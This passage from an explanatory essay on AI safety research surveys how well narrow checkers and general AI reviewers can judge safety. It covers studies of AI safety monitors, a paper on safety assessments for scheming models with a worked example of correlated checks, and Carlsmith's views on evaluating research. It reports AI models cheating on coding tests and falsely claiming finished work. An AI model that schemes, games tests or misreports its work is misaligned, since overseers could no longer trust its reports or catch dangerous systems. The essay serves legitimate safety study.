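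The paper's method combines a language model with formal checks. With it, even the smallest judge was accurate on the largest agents and did far better than the best ordinary judge. This is encouraging for narrow reviewers, but the researchers tested their own method on only one family of models and six known types of deception.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that language models can fail at a check that needs very little ability. Nine models acting as safety monitors scored on average about 39 percentage points below the best possible result, which a conventional program of about 20 lines achieved. There was no sign that more capable models had smaller shortfalls, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. Giving seven of the models a procedure to follow raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Most of the original shortfall came from the models not knowing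 what to compare.

In both studies, a weak checker did well once someone had turned the question into an exact comparison. The evidence is less favourable for open-ended judgement. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier findings that weak supervisors bring out only part of a stronger model's ability, and that better debaters make a language-model judge only modestly more accurate.

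### When the reviewer has to be general

Nobody has reduced the question of whether an AI system is safe to release to an exact comparison. To judge a whole design, a reviewer would need to understand the code, what the system learned in training, how people will use it and what an attacker might try. A tool that could do all this would itself be a general system, and people would need a reason to trust it.

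Splitting the job into smaller parts may not avoid the problem. Carlsmith imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers trying to evaluate new research in string theory. They would probably struggle even if the task were divided into small pieces and AI systems debated the arguments for them. But he points out that the first goal is only to evaluate alignment research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating superhuman research.

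Barstad has an imaginary friend raise this objection to his small checking programs. The friend suggests that many tasks may require general intelligence, and that early AI programs built on handwritten rules could not cope with the complexity of the real world. Barstad replies that those programs were crude compared with what a superintelligent system could write. He adds that people used to think, wrongly, that predicting how proteins fold was computationally hopeless.

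The protein example supports only part of his case. AlphaFold, the best-known system for predicting protein shapes, is narrow and extremely good, but it relies on a large neural network that nobody can read like an ordinary program. Scientists could trust its predictions because they could check them against the many protein structures they had already measured. There is no similar collection of advanced AI systems that people already know to be safe or unsafe.

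Barstad also suggests building different narrow tools around the same search procedure. People could test the procedure on problems whose answers they can check, such as chess puzzles, and then use it to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. Good results on the test problems would give them some confidence that the later search was thorough. But they would still need to score what it found, which is the hard part for many safety questions. Barstad accepts that scoring will be difficult for some tools, and expects people to improve imperfect scoring programs over time.

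Economic pressure also favours general reviewers. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI agents, which act for themselves, will outcompete tools that only give people information. Tools are slower because a person has to carry out or approve each action. He also expected agents to become better at purely intellectual work, because they can choose which data to examine, when to use other software and how long to think.

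His argument applies well to code review. A reviewer that can run code to check suspected problems will find more faults than one that can only read it. Companies have mostly chosen general agents for this job. ARIA likewise dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning after general models improved faster than expected.

The pressure to replace narrow tools is weaker where a conventional tool gives an exact answer with little effort. AI agents use proof checkers, compilers and fuzzers themselves and have little reason to replace them. Companies can also limit a general reviewer without taking away its tools, for example by letting it experiment on an isolated copy of the software and send out only a report. But buyers can't easily tell whether a reviewer would help another system deceive people, though they can easily count the faults it finds. Competition will therefore reward ability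 more reliably than it rewards these limits.

### From many checks to one judgement

A company could give narrow tools precise questions and have a person or a general system combine the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that combining the answers could produce a convincing but badly wrong conclusion, even if every answer is correct and no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

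The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. Their work ends in an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the system, and the new system helps assess its successor. The paper assumes that the first agents are not scheming.

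The researchers worry most about tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong, and they identify two that matter especially for a safety assessment.

Developers cannot safely give an advanced AI system the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or examinations of its internal activity. Somebody has to judge how much these reveal about how the system will behave in real use.

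The other difficulty is combining evidence that shares assumptions. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% estimate that a system is scheming and runs ten checks. A safe system always passes, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each check. If the checks are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes lower the estimate to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten checks rely on the same theory of how models represent their goals, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every system passes. A scheming system would pass all ten about 10% of the time, and a system that passes all ten would have about a 9% chance of being a schemer. The developer who treated the checks as independent has underestimated this risk by a factor of about 90. Running 90 more checks based on the same theory would still leave the risk at about 9%.

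Human researchers make these mistakes too, but the paper gives reasons to expect worse from AI research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` where the model under test can see it. They share training data and often parameters, so their errors are more alike. They can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and future work may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

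AI models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can often catch errors like these today, so these results are only weak evidence that people will miss future errors.

Other sciences correct many of their mistakes through later experiments. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. But in AI safety, an overconfident assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

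The researchers suggest ways to make the last step more reliable. Developers could map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, as some safety-case methods already do. An agent could also replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it showed. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would measure how much of the original findings the studies had preserved. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to consider. But the new studies could also preserve a wrong assumption from the original research.

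### Research that people can evaluate

Carlsmith also thinks that some alignment research is much harder to evaluate, and he sorts it by the evidence people can use.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | They measure it | Reducing how often a model flatters users on a test |
| Ordinary empirical science | They run experiments and test predictions | Finding out how a model represents a concept |
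| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Planning an overall strategy or identifying a new kind of threat |

He is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, because people have a good record of judging such work in other sciences. Their record is much weaker in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where experts still disagree after long debate. He says a safety case is partly conceptual because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He and the AI Security Institute researchers therefore expect trouble at the same step.

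They differ in how much they expect experiments to help. Carlsmith would have AI agents do a huge amount of empirical research on evaluation itself, such as testing ways to oversee other models, studying how models behave in unfamiliar situations and improving tools for examining models' internal activity. People could then use the results to judge conceptual work. He thinks developers may not need major conceptual advances to build AI researchers as good as the best human ones. He notes that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve similar evaluation problems in fields such as biology, although the solutions might come too late for AI safety.

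The Institute's researchers think the empirical work requires more judgement. An agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to design the test and how to interpret what the model does. Training agents on easier tasks might improve their judgement on harder ones, but people cannot confirm this without some way to evaluate the harder work.

Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. The researchers propose having some agents hide errors in research papers for people and other agents to find. They also suggest giving agents the records of finished research projects too recent to be in their training data, and comparing the agents' conclusions with the known results. Another option is to give non-experts problems that only experts can judge, and measure how much a reviewing method helps them. All these tests need someone who already knows the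 right answer, so they would be least informative about arguments that no human expert can evaluate.
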